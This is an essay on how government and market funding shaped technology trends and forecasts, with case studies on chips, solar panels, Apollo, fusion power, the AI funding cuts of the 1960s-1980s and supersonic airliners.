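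In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains what a roadmap is for. Chip making has many steps, and changing one requires changes to others by firms that cannot see each other's plans. A published target lets them all prepare for the same thing. Mody cites the historian David Brock's view that Moore's law resembles an act of Congress, in that the leading institutions agreed to keep it because it was useful. He also notes that chip makers had moved long-range research to equipment vendors, universities, consortia, governments and foundations. Part of a trend that looked entirely commercial therefore depended on public budgets.

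The argument that Moore's law is a self-fulfilling prophecy explains why the pace was regular better than it explains why density doubled every two years. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law Keeps Going, Defying Expectations*, the computer scientist Peter Denning allows that the law might be self-fulfilling but calls the constant rate a mystery. Physics and engineering limit which targets an industry can meet, so it cannot double density every two months just by agreeing to. Within those limits, a shared target determines how much of the possible progress the industry pays for.

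### Tuomi's dissent

Tuomi rejects most of this story, arguing that Moore's law never accurately described the industry and did not drive it, and that people preserved it by changing its definition and choosing convenient data. The popular version is a doubling every 18 months. Starting from the 2,250 transistors on Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, it predicts about 1.4 billion more transistors by 2000 than Intel's Pentium 4 had. Growth was also irregular. Transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then every 33, and every 54 in the Pentium families of the 1990s.

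Tuomi's own figures fit Moore's 1975 version better than his verdict suggests. Transistor counts rose from 2,250 to the Pentium 4's 42 million in 29 years, which is about 14.2 doublings, or one every two years. Much of the late increase came from adding memory to processor chips, which Tuomi regards as a change in what people were counting. He is right that growth was uneven and the trend loosely defined, but "never valid" seems too strong for a forecast with the correct long-run average.

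Tuomi's account of who paid is harder to dismiss. He says the industry repeatedly ran out of customers for its most advanced chips, and innovations elsewhere revived demand each time. Calculators and computer memory ended the slump of the late 1960s. Demand collapsed again in 1984 and 1985, and belief in Moore's law did not keep Intel in the DRAM business, because staying would have required $400 million of new plant with no prospect of profit. The IBM personal computer and Microsoft's software revived the market, and the internet did so again in the 1990s.

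MacKenzie and Tuomi can both be right, since a shared target can coordinate spending that only customers can sustain. But Tuomi's account gives forecasters more reason to worry, because the trend needed a new mass market about once a decade and the curve did not guarantee that one would appear.

### Chips in 2025 and 2026

Chips are still getting denser, but far more slowly. The chipmaker TSMC began volume production with its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. By the company's own figures, this process packs transistors a little over 15 percent more densely than the improved 3-nanometre process it had introduced two years before. Under Moore's 1975 rule, density would have doubled in that time. Designers keep total transistor counts rising by joining several pieces of silicon in one package, but this doesn't make each transistor cheaper.

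The cost per transistor has probably stopped falling at the leading edge. Mack explained in 2015 that the cost of a given area of finished silicon had been rising about 10 percent a year, but the area of each transistor was shrinking about 25 percent a year, so a transistor became roughly 17 percent cheaper annually. If transistor area shrinks by less than about 9 percent a year, the saving disappears. Mack thought people might look back on 2015 as the turning point. For the 2-nanometre process, press reports have put the price of a wafer 10 to 50 percent above that of a 3-nanometre wafer. Combined with a 15 percent gain in density, this makes a transistor between 4 percent cheaper and 30 percent more expensive.

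TSMC pays for its own expansion. It spent about $41 billion on plant and equipment in 2025, a third of its sales, and remained highly profitable. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year. Over half of its sales now come from high-performance computing, largely AI chips. Many of the companies buying these chips are spending investors' money ahead of the revenue they hope to earn, so investors indirectly pay for part of the newest factories. Governments are also funding chipmaking again. The United States set aside $39 billion for chip factories in 2022 and took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in 2025, because it wants a domestic supply. That need may last, but it has more to do with where factories are built than with how fast transistors shrink.

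### Solar panels, from one government to the next

Solar panels depended on governments for much longer, and no single government paid throughout. Bell Labs made the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and for years satellites were almost the only use that justified the price. After the oil embargo of 1973, the United States paid for research to make panels cheap enough to use on the ground, and bought them in batches with stricter specifications each time. The Reagan administration cut the programme sharply in the early 1980s.

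Japan had started its own research programme in 1974 and kept it going. Japanese electronics firms also found a small commercial market for solar cells in pocket calculators. In 1994 the government began paying up to half the cost of rooftop systems, then gradually reduced the subsidy and ended it in the mid-2000s. By then Germany was creating a much larger market. A 2000 law guaranteed owners of new solar installations about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, funded through electricity bills. This arrangement was unusually hard to withdraw because it did not need a yearly budget vote and the government could lower the rate only for new installations.

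German demand then paid for Chinese factories. Chinese firms bought Western equipment, raised money on American stock exchanges, borrowed with the help of local governments and exported most of their output to Europe. When Germany cut its guaranteed prices, annual installations there fell from about 7.5 gigawatts in 2012 to under 2 in 2014. World installations rose over the same two years, from about 30 to about 40 gigawatts, because China had introduced its own guaranteed price in 2011 and Japan and the United States were also buying more. The German figures alone would have suggested that support was collapsing, but manufacturers were selling to other countries instead.

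Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules*, estimated why solar panels became about 97 percent cheaper between 1980 and 2012, a fall of roughly 10 percent a year. They wrote the cost of a panel as a formula containing quantities such as its efficiency, the price of silicon and the size of the factory, then calculated how much the change in each contributed. Higher efficiency accounted for almost a quarter of the fall. Public and private research was the largest underlying cause over the whole period, with economies of scale nearly as important after 2001. They attributed about 60 percent of the fall to policies that enlarged the market. That figure includes the effects of research and factories that private firms paid for, on the reasoning that firms would not have spent the money without a subsidised market.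 This is plausible for most of the period, but it makes 60 percent an estimate of what policy brought about directly and indirectly, and governments themselves paid for much less.

The policy scholar Gregory Nemet reached a compatible result in *Beyond the Learning Curve* (2006). From 1980 to 2001, larger factories accounted for 43 percent of the reduction in solar module costs, higher efficiency for 30 percent and cheaper silicon for 12 percent. Nemet found that production experience explained these changes only weakly. Manufacturers of commercial cells achieved only six of the 16 record improvements in laboratory cells since 1980. Factory size depended on expected sales, so a credible promise of future support could lower costs before governments had spent most of the money, though a promise that investors doubted would have done much less.

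Market demand now provides most of the support for solar power that policy once did. Panels sold for around 10 cents per watt in 2025, and in much of the world new solar plants are the cheapest source of additional electricity. But policy still affects demand. China ended guaranteed prices for new projects from June 2025, and installations dropped from about 93 gigawatts in May to about 14 in June. Much of the drop came from developers rushing to finish projects before the deadline. Most large manufacturers also lost money in 2024 and 2025 because the industry had built too many factories. So although customers want panels, current sales do not comfortably fund further improvements.

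### Seeing a handover coming

The histories of chips and solar power suggest several signs that a trend no longer depends on its first payer. A strong sign is that the first payer's share of purchases falls while its total spending still rises, as happened with American government purchases of chips in the 1960s. If the share falls because the first payer is cutting back, the new customers may not have arrived yet. Small unsubsidised markets, even odd ones like calculators, are another good sign because they show that somebody will pay the full price. Continued growth after a cut in support is better evidence still. After Germany reduced its support for solar power, world demand kept growing, which a forecaster in 2014 could have read as a sign that the industry no longer depended on any single government.

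A forecaster can also estimate how long support must last. If a technology costs k times as much as its competitor, and its cost falls at rate r relative to that competitor, it needs support for about ln(k)/r years. A technology that costs three times as much, with a relative cost that falls 10 percent a year, needs support for about 11 years, which spans two or three elections in most democracies.

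Over those 11 years, the yearly bill rises before it falls. Suppose the government pays the difference in cost on every unit and sales double every two years. The subsidy per unit falls from the start, but the number of units grows faster, so the total bill rises until between the seventh and eighth year, when it is almost three times its starting level. By then the subsidy per unit has fallen by 80 percent and the technology needs only three or four more years of help. Pressure to cut the subsidy is therefore likely to be greatest shortly before the technology can compete without it. Germany's cuts of 2012 came after three years of record installations. A forecaster who sees a subsidy bill rising steeply should work out how close the technology is to competing without subsidy before treating the bill as a sign of failure.

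## What happened when Apollo and fusion research lost their money

Chips and solar panels found new buyers before or soon after their first government backers cut funding. Two other technologies of the same period, crewed flight beyond Earth orbit and nuclear fusion power, did not. They make good test cases because experts published dates for future milestones in both while budgets were still rising, and officials recorded what meeting those dates would cost.

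### What experts expected of space in 1964

In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force, tried out a method of forecasting up to fifty years ahead. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the method, which RAND called Delphi. Each expert filled in a questionnaire alone, received a summary of everyone's answers and some of the dissenters' reasons, and then answered again. This was meant to keep a forceful speaker or a famous colleague from swaying the group. RAND approached about 150 people, and 82 replied at least once. They were divided into six panels, one of which dealt with space.

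For each event, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave it an even chance of having happened, and took the median of those years. The space panel expected a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984. It expected people to have landed on Mars and factories on the Moon to be making rocket propellant by 2000. The panel's list is ordered by median date, and the Mars landing comes before propellant manufacture, which had a median of 1990. The median for the Mars landing therefore fell between 1985 and 1990.

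The experts also gave dates by which they felt 90 percent sure. These were typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance dates, which would make the space panel 90 percent sure of a Mars landing by about 2010.

Time's *The Futurists* soon gave the general public a stronger version of the forecast. It reported that 82 scientists had agreed on a lunar base and a Mars landing before 2000, although 82 was the total number of people on all six panels. The panel's optimism was not unusual. Day's *Forever Mars* quotes the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who judged from the technology of 1962 that a large Mars expedition would be possible in fifteen or twenty years, for a tiny fraction of the yearly defence budget. Less than a decade earlier, his estimate had pointed to about 2054.

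RAND's experts did better on other topics. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a look back at the study for RAND, lists artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation among the forecasts that came true. The experts were clearly wrong about some things, such as chemical control of ageing. Within space, the panel expected a global system of communication satellites by 1968, and the international consortium Intelsat completed one in 1969. The big misses were about sending people to other worlds, by far the most expensive item on the list.

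Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space panel agreed unusually closely on events less than 15 years away, and attributed this to the firm timetable the specialists expected to keep. That timetable was firm because Congress was paying for it. The experts' agreement was therefore much better evidence of NASA's schedule in 1964 than of whether anyone would pay for the next one.

The space panel gave only one set of dates, but the weapons panel in the same study gave two. One assumed that work on each new weapon went on at the current pace, and the other that the government launched a crash programme. The panel expected a crash programme to cut the wait at least in half for more than half of the weapons. When the members then had to name a single date, they had to guess whether a crash programme would happen, and the precision of their answers fell by about 30 percent. This let RAND measure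 how much uncertainty about support added to uncertainty about technology.

### The options Nixon received in 1969

Two months after the first Moon landing, the Space Task Group, a committee under Vice President Spiro Agnew, advised President Nixon on what the United States could do next in space. Its report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), claimed that NASA had the organisation and technology to land people on Mars within 15 years. The committee recommended a landing before the end of the century as a long-range goal, without committing the government to a date, and set out what different dates would cost.

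| Path | NASA's yearly budget | First Mars landing |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest pace that technology allowed | More than the committee thought the government could fund | 1981 in NASA's earliest plan |
| Option I | From $4 billion to between $8 billion and $10 billion in 1980 | Mid-1980s |
| Option II | About $4 billion for two years, $5.7 billion in 1976, nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s | 1986 |
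| Option III | The same as Option II, without the later peak | Decision postponed |
| Lowest budget | Falling gradually to between $2 billion and $3 billion | None, and no human spaceflight after Apollo |

Time's *The Price of Mars* described three options for Mars, each with its own price. The target dates were 1983, 1986 (Option II), or some time after 1990 if Congress kept NASA below $6 billion a year. Agnew favoured 1986, and the magazine expected Nixon to agree, partly because he could put off any firm commitment until 1976, the last year of a possible second term. This made Option II easy to accept but also easy to abandon. Nearly all the money for Mars would have had to come from Nixon's successors.

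Support for NASA was already falling when the Space Task Group proposed going to Mars. By the group's own figures, NASA's yearly spending had peaked at almost $6 billion, with 420,000 people working for the agency and its contractors. Over the next three years, spending fell by a third, to about $4 billion, and the workforce fell by more than half, to about 190,000. The group warned that the remaining teams would need a new goal if the country wanted to keep them together.

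They also thought human spaceflight had a minimum workable budget. A very small programme would still need factories, launch sites, mission control and trained crews, so it would waste skilled labour and could become unsafe. They believed the only way to make deep, lasting cuts was to stop flying people altogether.

### Why the money went

Apollo lost its funding mainly because, as the Space Task Group itself said, the United States had for the time being won the race with the Soviet Union. In 1961, frustration at Soviet successes had helped the public accept the cost of a Moon landing, but that frustration had gone by 1969. The government had funded Apollo to achieve a political goal, and it had achieved it. President Kennedy privately told NASA's administrator in 1962 that beating the Soviets justified the expense, and that he was otherwise "not that interested in space".

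Spending began to fall about three years before the landing, so victory in the Moon race explains only part of the decline. Some of the fall was normal for a large engineering project, which spends most of its money on design, test stands and factories before anything flies. The rest came from competition for funds. The Vietnam War and new social programmes were taking up more of the federal budget, and Congress gave little money to the projects NASA wanted to start after Apollo. In 1968, before anyone had walked on the Moon, NASA decided to stop making Saturn V rockets. The end of the race better explains why no comparable programme replaced Apollo than why the cuts began.

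Nixon adopted none of the options as written. In March 1970 he said that space spending would have to compete with other national priorities, and he set no date for Mars. NASA cancelled three planned Moon landings that year. In 1972 Nixon approved the reusable Space Shuttle but not the space station it was meant to supply. By 1974 NASA was spending a little over $3 billion a year, which was less than $2.5 billion at 1969 prices. The Space Task Group had thought a budget that small could not support human spaceflight.

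Nixon kept human spaceflight anyway, and the result was close to what the committee had feared. No American astronaut flew between July 1975 and April 1981. Options I, II and III would have had both the shuttle and the station ready by 1977 at the latest. According to *Visions of Spaceflight* (2020), President Reagan gave NASA permission to build its "long-postponed" station only in January 1984.

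The Soviet Union also gave up on the Moon. In 1969 the Space Task Group saw no sign that the Soviets were retreating from space, but all four test launches of their Moon rocket failed, and they abandoned it in 1974. The rivalry had kept both governments funding Moon programs, and once it ended neither had a reason to pursue the Moon alone.

### The parts of space that kept advancing

Satellites did not depend on the space race. By 1969 they were already carrying telephone calls, monitoring the weather and helping ships navigate. Military space spending had risen gradually to about $2 billion a year while NASA's budget fell. The Defense Department chose its space projects case by case, comparing each with what ships, aircraft and ground equipment could do. These projects met a need that lasted after the Moon landing. The first satellites of what became GPS went up in 1978, and telephone companies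 and broadcasters paid for a growing fleet of communication satellites.

Scientific probes also continued, with less secure funding. NASA launched Pioneer 10 on a path out of the solar system in 1972, although the RAND space panel had expected small uncrewed probes to do so only after people had landed on Mars. Two Viking landers reached Mars in 1976. After 1978, NASA launched no planetary mission for more than ten years. Probes had continued through the 1970s because they cost less than crewed missions, but they depended on the same yearly budget and had no customers.

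Between 1969 and 1980, some parts of space technology improved steadily and one part stopped, although they used many of the same rockets and engineers. The parts that did best provided services that people on Earth wanted. A forecaster who treated "progress in space" as a single trend would have missed this difference.

### What Apollo can and cannot prove

Apollo is a weaker example of lost support than it appears, because its budget had never been normal. NASA's spending grew more than tenfold between 1960 and 1966, when it took over 4 percent of the federal budget. The experts of 1964 made their forecasts in the middle of this climb. By the mid-1970s NASA's share was about 1 percent. Much of the decline was a return to what a government spends on exploration when it isn't in a race. A forecaster looking at a similar surge should treat spending before it as a serious estimate of spending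 afterwards.

No one can show that more money would have put people on Mars in the 1980s. The Space Task Group listed what NASA still lacked, including life support reliable enough for the trip, better power and propulsion, and medical knowledge of flights lasting 500 to 600 days. The longest flight by 1969 had lasted 14 days, and more than half a century later the record for a single flight is still about 437 days. The 15-year claim therefore assumed that engineers would solve several problems they had barely begun to study. But the cuts alone were enough to rule out a landing in the 1980s.

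The Moon base is better evidence because the money ran out while the engineering was going reasonably well. NASA landed crews on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, which showed that the transport worked. A permanent base would have required longer stays, more cargo and new equipment, but most of the early steps extended what NASA was already doing. The same happened to NERVA, a nuclear rocket engine that every one of the committee's options included. NASA had ground-tested it, but the government cancelled it in 1973, when no mission that needed it had any funding.

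### A fusion forecast with a price attached

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the Sun. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which must be heated to about 100 million degrees. No solid container can hold gas that hot, so most programmes confine it with magnetic fields. In the late 1960s Soviet physicists reported much better confinement in a doughnut-shaped device, the tokamak, and other countries rushed to build their own.

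In 1964, RAND's science panel gave a median date of 1986 for controlled fusion power, with the middle half of the answers running from 1980 to 2000. The panel did not estimate what meeting that date would cost. In 1976, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), then responsible for federal energy research, published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, a rare long-range technology forecast with a yearly budget for each date.

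The planners treated physics and engineering results as technical influences on the pace. They treated the perceived need for fusion, the nation's intent (what it expected, by when, and with what priority) and funding as matters of policy. They wrote that the programme needed several plans because "NEED, INTENT, and FUNDING are finally decided by others", and they drew up five. Each led to a demonstration plant, a full power station that would show electricity companies that fusion worked.

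| Path | How the money would arrive | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | Steady support at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | No total |
| II. Moderately expanding | Growing, but new projects wait for funds | Early 21st century, about 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | Projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
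| IV. Accelerated | Many problems tackled at once | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | All reasonable requests met at once | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

ERDA summarised the cost as roughly $15 billion, which is over $70 billion at today's consumer prices. The slower paths were not cheaper. Path II would have spent less each year than path IV but more in total, because laboratories need staff and power every year until the work is finished. Operating costs came to $10.1 billion on path II and $8.3 billion on path IV, while construction cost between $5 billion and $6 billion on both. The fastest path was the exception, because it would have built many more large machines in parallel. A government that intended to finish would have saved nothing by going slowly, though it would have kept the option of stopping.

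The planners also estimated how much scientific results could change the date. Path III included a review of tokamaks in 1979. Good results could bring the plant's start forward from 1998 to about 1995, and poor results could delay it to about 2005. By these estimates, physics and engineering could shift the date by about ten years. Funding could shift it by about 15 years across the paths that led to a plant, and funding at the level of path I could mean that no plant was built.

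These estimates came from people who wanted the programme to go ahead. They admitted that they could not quantify how the risk of failure differed between paths. They also noted that a programme could aim for the same date with less money by skipping some tests and accepting more risk. Each cost estimate therefore depended on the level of caution as well as the target date.

### What Congress promised and what it paid

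In October 1980 President Carter signed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort leading to a demonstration plant around the end of the century. The Act had overwhelming support, but Congress still had to vote the money each year, and it didn't. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) records that the government never implemented the Act.

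Stephen Dean chaired the team that prepared the 1976 plan and later ran Fusion Power Associates, which promotes fusion, so his judgments about what might have been need some discounting. The budget figures he reports, however, are easy to compare with the plan. In 1990 the magnetic fusion programme received $318 million, or about $160 million to $180 million in 1978 dollars, depending on the price index. For that year path II had required $613 million and path III $746 million. By 1997 the budget was down to $225 million, or around $100 million in 1978 dollars, which was less than a fifth of what path II required and less than the programme had received in 1976, before the plan began.

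Work on three large tokamaks began in the 1970s: the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) in New Jersey, JET in England and JT-60 in Japan. The United States never built the machine meant to follow TFTR. In 1986 the Department of Energy also shut down a newly completed $372 million machine at the Livermore laboratory in California without running any experiments on it. That machine used magnetic mirrors, the main alternative to the tokamak in the 1976 plan.

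Fusion budgets fell mostly because the need for fusion became less pressing. Congress had funded the research generously during the energy crisis of the 1970s. When Reagan took office in January 1981, he declared the crisis over, and oil prices collapsed a few years later. In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, found that poor technical performance had not caused the budget decline. That finding carries more weight than Dean's own view because the agency had no programme to defend.

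The government's aims for fusion changed as well. Impatient with delays to ITER, a planned international test reactor, Congress cut the fusion budget from $365 million in 1995 to $244 million in 1996. It told the Department of Energy to stop working to a schedule and concentrate on the underlying science. On instructions from Congress, the department shut down TFTR in 1997 and left ITER in 1998. Meanwhile, the government moved fusion from the energy budget to the science budget, with no deadline for delivering a power station. A White House budget official explained in 1999 that "we see fusion as a science program and not an energy technology program".

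The official target dates for an American fusion demonstration plant show the effect of losing funding. The 1976 reference plan set a date of 1998, 22 years away. In 1990 an expert committee set a date of 2025, 35 years away, on condition that the budget almost doubled to $620 million by 1996. The restructured programme of 1996 had no target date. In the American programme, at least, each date depended on funding that the government then failed to provide. People who joke that fusion is always thirty years away, as if physicists kept getting the date wrong, overlook this condition.

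### Would the money have bought a power station?

The planners wrote that with low funding a practical fusion system "might never be built", and nobody has built one. But we would see the same result if fusion were much harder than they thought. No country ever funded path III, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

The machines that governments did pay for give some idea of how reliable the planners' assumptions were. The planners expected TFTR to start in mid-1981, and it started in December 1982, a modest delay for a new kind of machine. In 1994 it reached its target of about 10 million watts of fusion power, but heating the fuel took roughly four times as much. Dean writes that all three large tokamaks approached breakeven, the point at which fusion releases as much energy as the heating supplies. That seems generous, because the best result with deuterium-tritium fuel, at JET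 in 1997, returned about two thirds of the heating power, and JT-60 never used tritium, so its breakeven figure is a calculation of what it would have achieved with tritium fuel.

Besides slowing fusion research, the cuts reduced its chance of finding a better reactor design. The 1976 plan would have tested several alternatives to the tokamak, partly because a doughnut-shaped reactor is awkward to build and repair. As budgets shrank in the 1980s, managers protected the tokamak by taking money from the other designs. Many scientists doubted that a tokamak would ever make an economical power station, and in the early 1990s their objections, which Dean describes as a revolt "of sorts", slowed the tokamak programme as well.

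ITER is the strongest reason to doubt the planners' dates. The 1976 plan called for a similar machine after TFTR, to be finished in about 1985 after six years of work. The United States rejoined ITER in 2003, and in 2006 seven partners signed the agreement to build it in France, with first operation due in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research will start in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039. ITER has had funding throughout, although the partners have sometimes paid late and its cost has risen several times over. Some of the delay came from repairing faulty components, including misshapen joints in the main vessel and cracked cooling pipes.

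A supporter of the original plan could reply that weak support caused ITER's troubles. No government would pay for the whole machine, so seven partners share the cost and each makes some of the parts in its own factories, including enormous components that must fit together to within millimetres. A single well-funded national programme might have avoided some of this. Still, the management structure alone is unlikely to explain a gap between six years and more than a quarter of a century, which suggests that path III would have missed 1998 by a wide margin even with full funding.

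Laser fusion is a clearer test because its funding continued. In laser fusion, powerful lasers crush a tiny fuel pellet until it ignites. The American programme is funded from the nuclear weapons budget, since ignition helps scientists check that ageing warheads still work without exploding one. That need did not depend on the price of oil. In 1997, while magnetic fusion was losing funding, construction was beginning on the National Ignition Facility, a laser at Livermore that cost about $3.5 billion.

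In 2004, Dean gave the National Ignition Facility's target date for ignition as about 2010. The laboratory missed that date, and a dedicated campaign to achieve ignition failed in 2012. Because the weapons programme kept funding the work, researchers could keep changing the targets and the laser pulses. In December 2022 they got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and they have since passed 8 megajoules. Ignition came about 12 years late despite steady funding, but that funding paid for the ten years of attempts after the campaign failed. A programme that had to justify itself as an energy source might well have lost its funding in 2012. The facility is still far from being a power station, since its lasers draw around 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot.

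Investors are the newest source of money for fusion. Private fusion companies had raised close to $10 billion by the middle of 2025, most of it since 2021, and investment continued into 2026. That total is about a seventh of the inflation-adjusted cost of the 1976 plan, and it is split between dozens of companies with different designs. The best-funded, Commonwealth Fusion Systems in Massachusetts, is building a tokamak much smaller than ITER. It relies on superconducting tape that can produce stronger magnetic fields. Manufacturers developed that tape largely for other uses, so part of the technology fusion needed kept improving while fusion itself was short of money.

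Because of private funding, long-range fusion forecasts now have to account for investors' patience as well as governments' yearly funding votes. Fusion companies have promised electricity in the late 2020s and the 2030s, and in 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy power from one of them, Helion, starting in 2028. None of them sells fusion power yet, so they depend on investors, who could lose confidence and stop funding them after a few missed deadlines.

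## Telling lost support from technical failure

Officials recorded why Apollo and magnetic fusion lost funding, and the reasons were mostly political. In other cases, the cause is harder to identify. When a budget falls and progress then stops, the cut may have caused the stall, or funders may have left because the results were already disappointing. Forecasters need to distinguish the two, because a programme that failed for technical reasons is poor evidence about the risk of losing support.

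Four questions help to separate the two explanations.

| Question | Points to lost support | Points to technical limits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did performance slow before the money did? | It was still improving when the cut came | It had already slowed | Insiders may expect trouble and leave early |
| Did funders elsewhere continue, and with what result? | They got further | They got stuck in the same place | They may have had different needs |
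| Did progress resume when money returned? | Yes, soon afterwards | No, or progress came first and attracted the money | Skilled people may have left in the meantime |
| Did related technologies cut at the same time stall too? | Most of them did | Only this one did | One cause, such as cheap oil, can remove both budgets and customers |

The answers often conflict, usually because both causes were at work.

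### Machine translation after 1966

Machine translation was the first branch of AI to lose its funding. The US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had paid for about ten years of research, mainly to read Russian science. In 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reported in November 1966 that useful machine translation did not exist and that there was no prospect of it. John Hutchins, the field's historian, writes in *ALPAC* (1996) that substantial American funding then stopped for about twenty years.

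Results had disappointed well before that. After eight years, the Georgetown University team still needed people to correct the computer's output, and in 1962 the corrected text took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary translation. The Air Force's system delivered documents in 109 days, while outside translators took at least 65. Uncorrected output took about twice as long to read as a human translation, so the committee calculated that a human translator was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Some government-funded projects had also ended before the committee reported, including those at Washington and Michigan in 1962 and Harvard in 1964.

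The committee was unfair in places. It compared general-purpose systems with a 1954 demonstration that handled only a few prepared sentences, which made the field seem to be going backwards. Its figure of $20 million in spending included work that had little to do with translation, and Hutchins puts the sum closer to $12 million to $13 million. It also judged the research only by whether it would help American agencies read Russian, and those agencies had plenty of translators. One had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

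Funders with other needs continued to support machine translation. The European Commission, which publishes in many languages, bought the Systran system in 1976 from a developer who had once worked on the Georgetown project. Canada began translating weather forecasts by computer around the same time. These systems were useful for rough drafts and narrow subjects, but none translated general text well. Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, describes a 1980s revival that relied on new methods. Good general translation came only in the 2010s, when neural networks could learn from enormous collections of translated documents that did not exist in 1966. So the withdrawal of American funding probably delayed some modest practical tools, but more money in 1966 would not have produced a good general translator by 1980.

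### The Lighthill report

British AI research lost its support after the Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field and published his report in 1973. Lighthill approved of research on industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he thought the work meant to connect the two, much of it on general-purpose robots, had achieved little.

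His main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs of the time solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps. If each step offers ten choices, every further step multiplies the work by ten, so a computer ten times faster can search only one step further ahead. This was a sound criticism of the methods then in use and a reason to expect slow progress whatever the budget.

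However, the review was less independent than it looked. The historian Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the Council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Council was worried about costs, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), and a funder that already wants to spend less is a poor judge of whether a field has failed. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research at Stanford, also objected to the standard Lighthill applied. In a public debate, he pointed out that physicists had studied turbulence, Lighthill's own subject, for a century without fully understanding it.

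American agencies also cut their open-ended AI research in the 1970s, but kept more of it going. Laboratories there produced the expert systems that companies began buying around 1980. British researchers therefore fell behind for lack of money while the field kept advancing. In 1982 a new review for the Council recommended upgrading the AI group at Edinburgh. The following year the government launched a £350 million computing programme with industry, mainly because Japan had announced a large one.

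### The collapse of expert systems

An expert system applies hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists. The best-known, XCON, helped the computer maker Digital Equipment configure customers' orders and saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. By 1987 XCON had more than 6,000 rules, and engineers had to change about half of them every year. Systems in less orderly settings were even harder to maintain, and failed on cases their programmers had not foreseen.

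Many of these programs ran on specialised computers. That market collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. Public funding also fell. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, with goals that included a self-driving military vehicle, and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. From 1987, new managers sharply cut the initiative's AI work. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists the end of the initiative among cases of abandoned technology, and notes that the agency moved the money to applied computing such as simulating nuclear explosions.

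Japan's government steadily funded its Fifth Generation project, which built computers for logical reasoning, from 1982 to 1992, at a cost of more than 50 billion yen. The project met some of its engineering targets but found almost no customers. American work, whose funding was interrupted, had similarly disappointing results, which suggests that the methods were the problem.

### What more money could have bought

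The revival of AI gives some idea of how much the earlier cuts mattered. In 2012 a University of Toronto team won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules. They trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, and gamers had paid for much of the hardware's development. The result then brought large investments back to the field.

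William Nordhaus estimated that computer power grew 55 percent a year, which implies more than a 200,000-fold increase between the Lighthill report in 1973 and 2001. At that rate, a laboratory that doubled its computing budget in 1973 would have been roughly nineteen months ahead of the trend, and one with ten times the budget about five years ahead. If computing power was the main obstacle, generous funding in the 1970s could have brought the breakthroughs of the 2010s forward by a few years at most.

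The calculation leaves out the choice of methods. Maas suggests in *Paths Untaken* that early attention and funding for rule-based AI may have delayed neural networks by decades. This is hard to test, but a small neural-network community did survive, partly on modest Canadian grants, and had worked out most of the basic technique by the late 1980s. More support would probably have produced larger experiments and more trained researchers, and perhaps earlier use of graphics cards. Lost funding therefore explains part of the delay, and a larger part for neural networks than for AI as a whole. Slow computers and a shortage of data explain most of the rest.

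### Supersonic passenger flight

Supersonic airliners are a cleaner test, because four governments paid for them at the same time. President Kennedy announced an American programme in 1963. Boeing won the contract with a movable-wing design meant to fly at 2.7 times the speed of sound, but gave up the movable wings in 1968 because they were too heavy. In March 1971, after the government had spent about $1 billion, both houses of Congress voted narrowly to stop funding the programme, before Boeing had finished a prototype.

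Britain and France kept going with Concorde, which they had agreed in 1962 to build together for an estimated £150 million. Development eventually cost more than £1 billion, partly because of inflation. Concorde worked well, carrying about 100 passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from the late 1970s. But only the two countries' state airlines bought it, and 14 aircraft entered service. Pan Am and TWA, whose orders would probably have brought in other airlines, turned it down in January 1973, months before the oil crisis. The Soviet Union built the Tu-144, which made just 55 passenger flights in 1977 and 1978.

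Much of Concorde's trouble came from aerodynamics. An aircraft at Mach 2 creates shock waves that add drag. Concorde got roughly seven units of lift for each unit of drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747, and burned several times as much fuel per passenger. British Airways made an operating profit on Concorde from the mid-1980s, mainly from business travellers and celebrities, but its fares never had to repay the cost of development. No manufacturer could see a way to pay for a successor. The airlines retired the fleet in 2003, following the crash near Paris in 2000 and the fall in air travel after the September 2001 attacks.

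If Congress had kept funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, the United States would probably have had an aircraft like Concorde, but larger and more expensive. Later funding did not change the result. NASA spent well over $1 billion in the 1990s on research for a 300-seat supersonic airliner, and ended the work in 1999 after Boeing concluded that it could not build one profitably any time soon.

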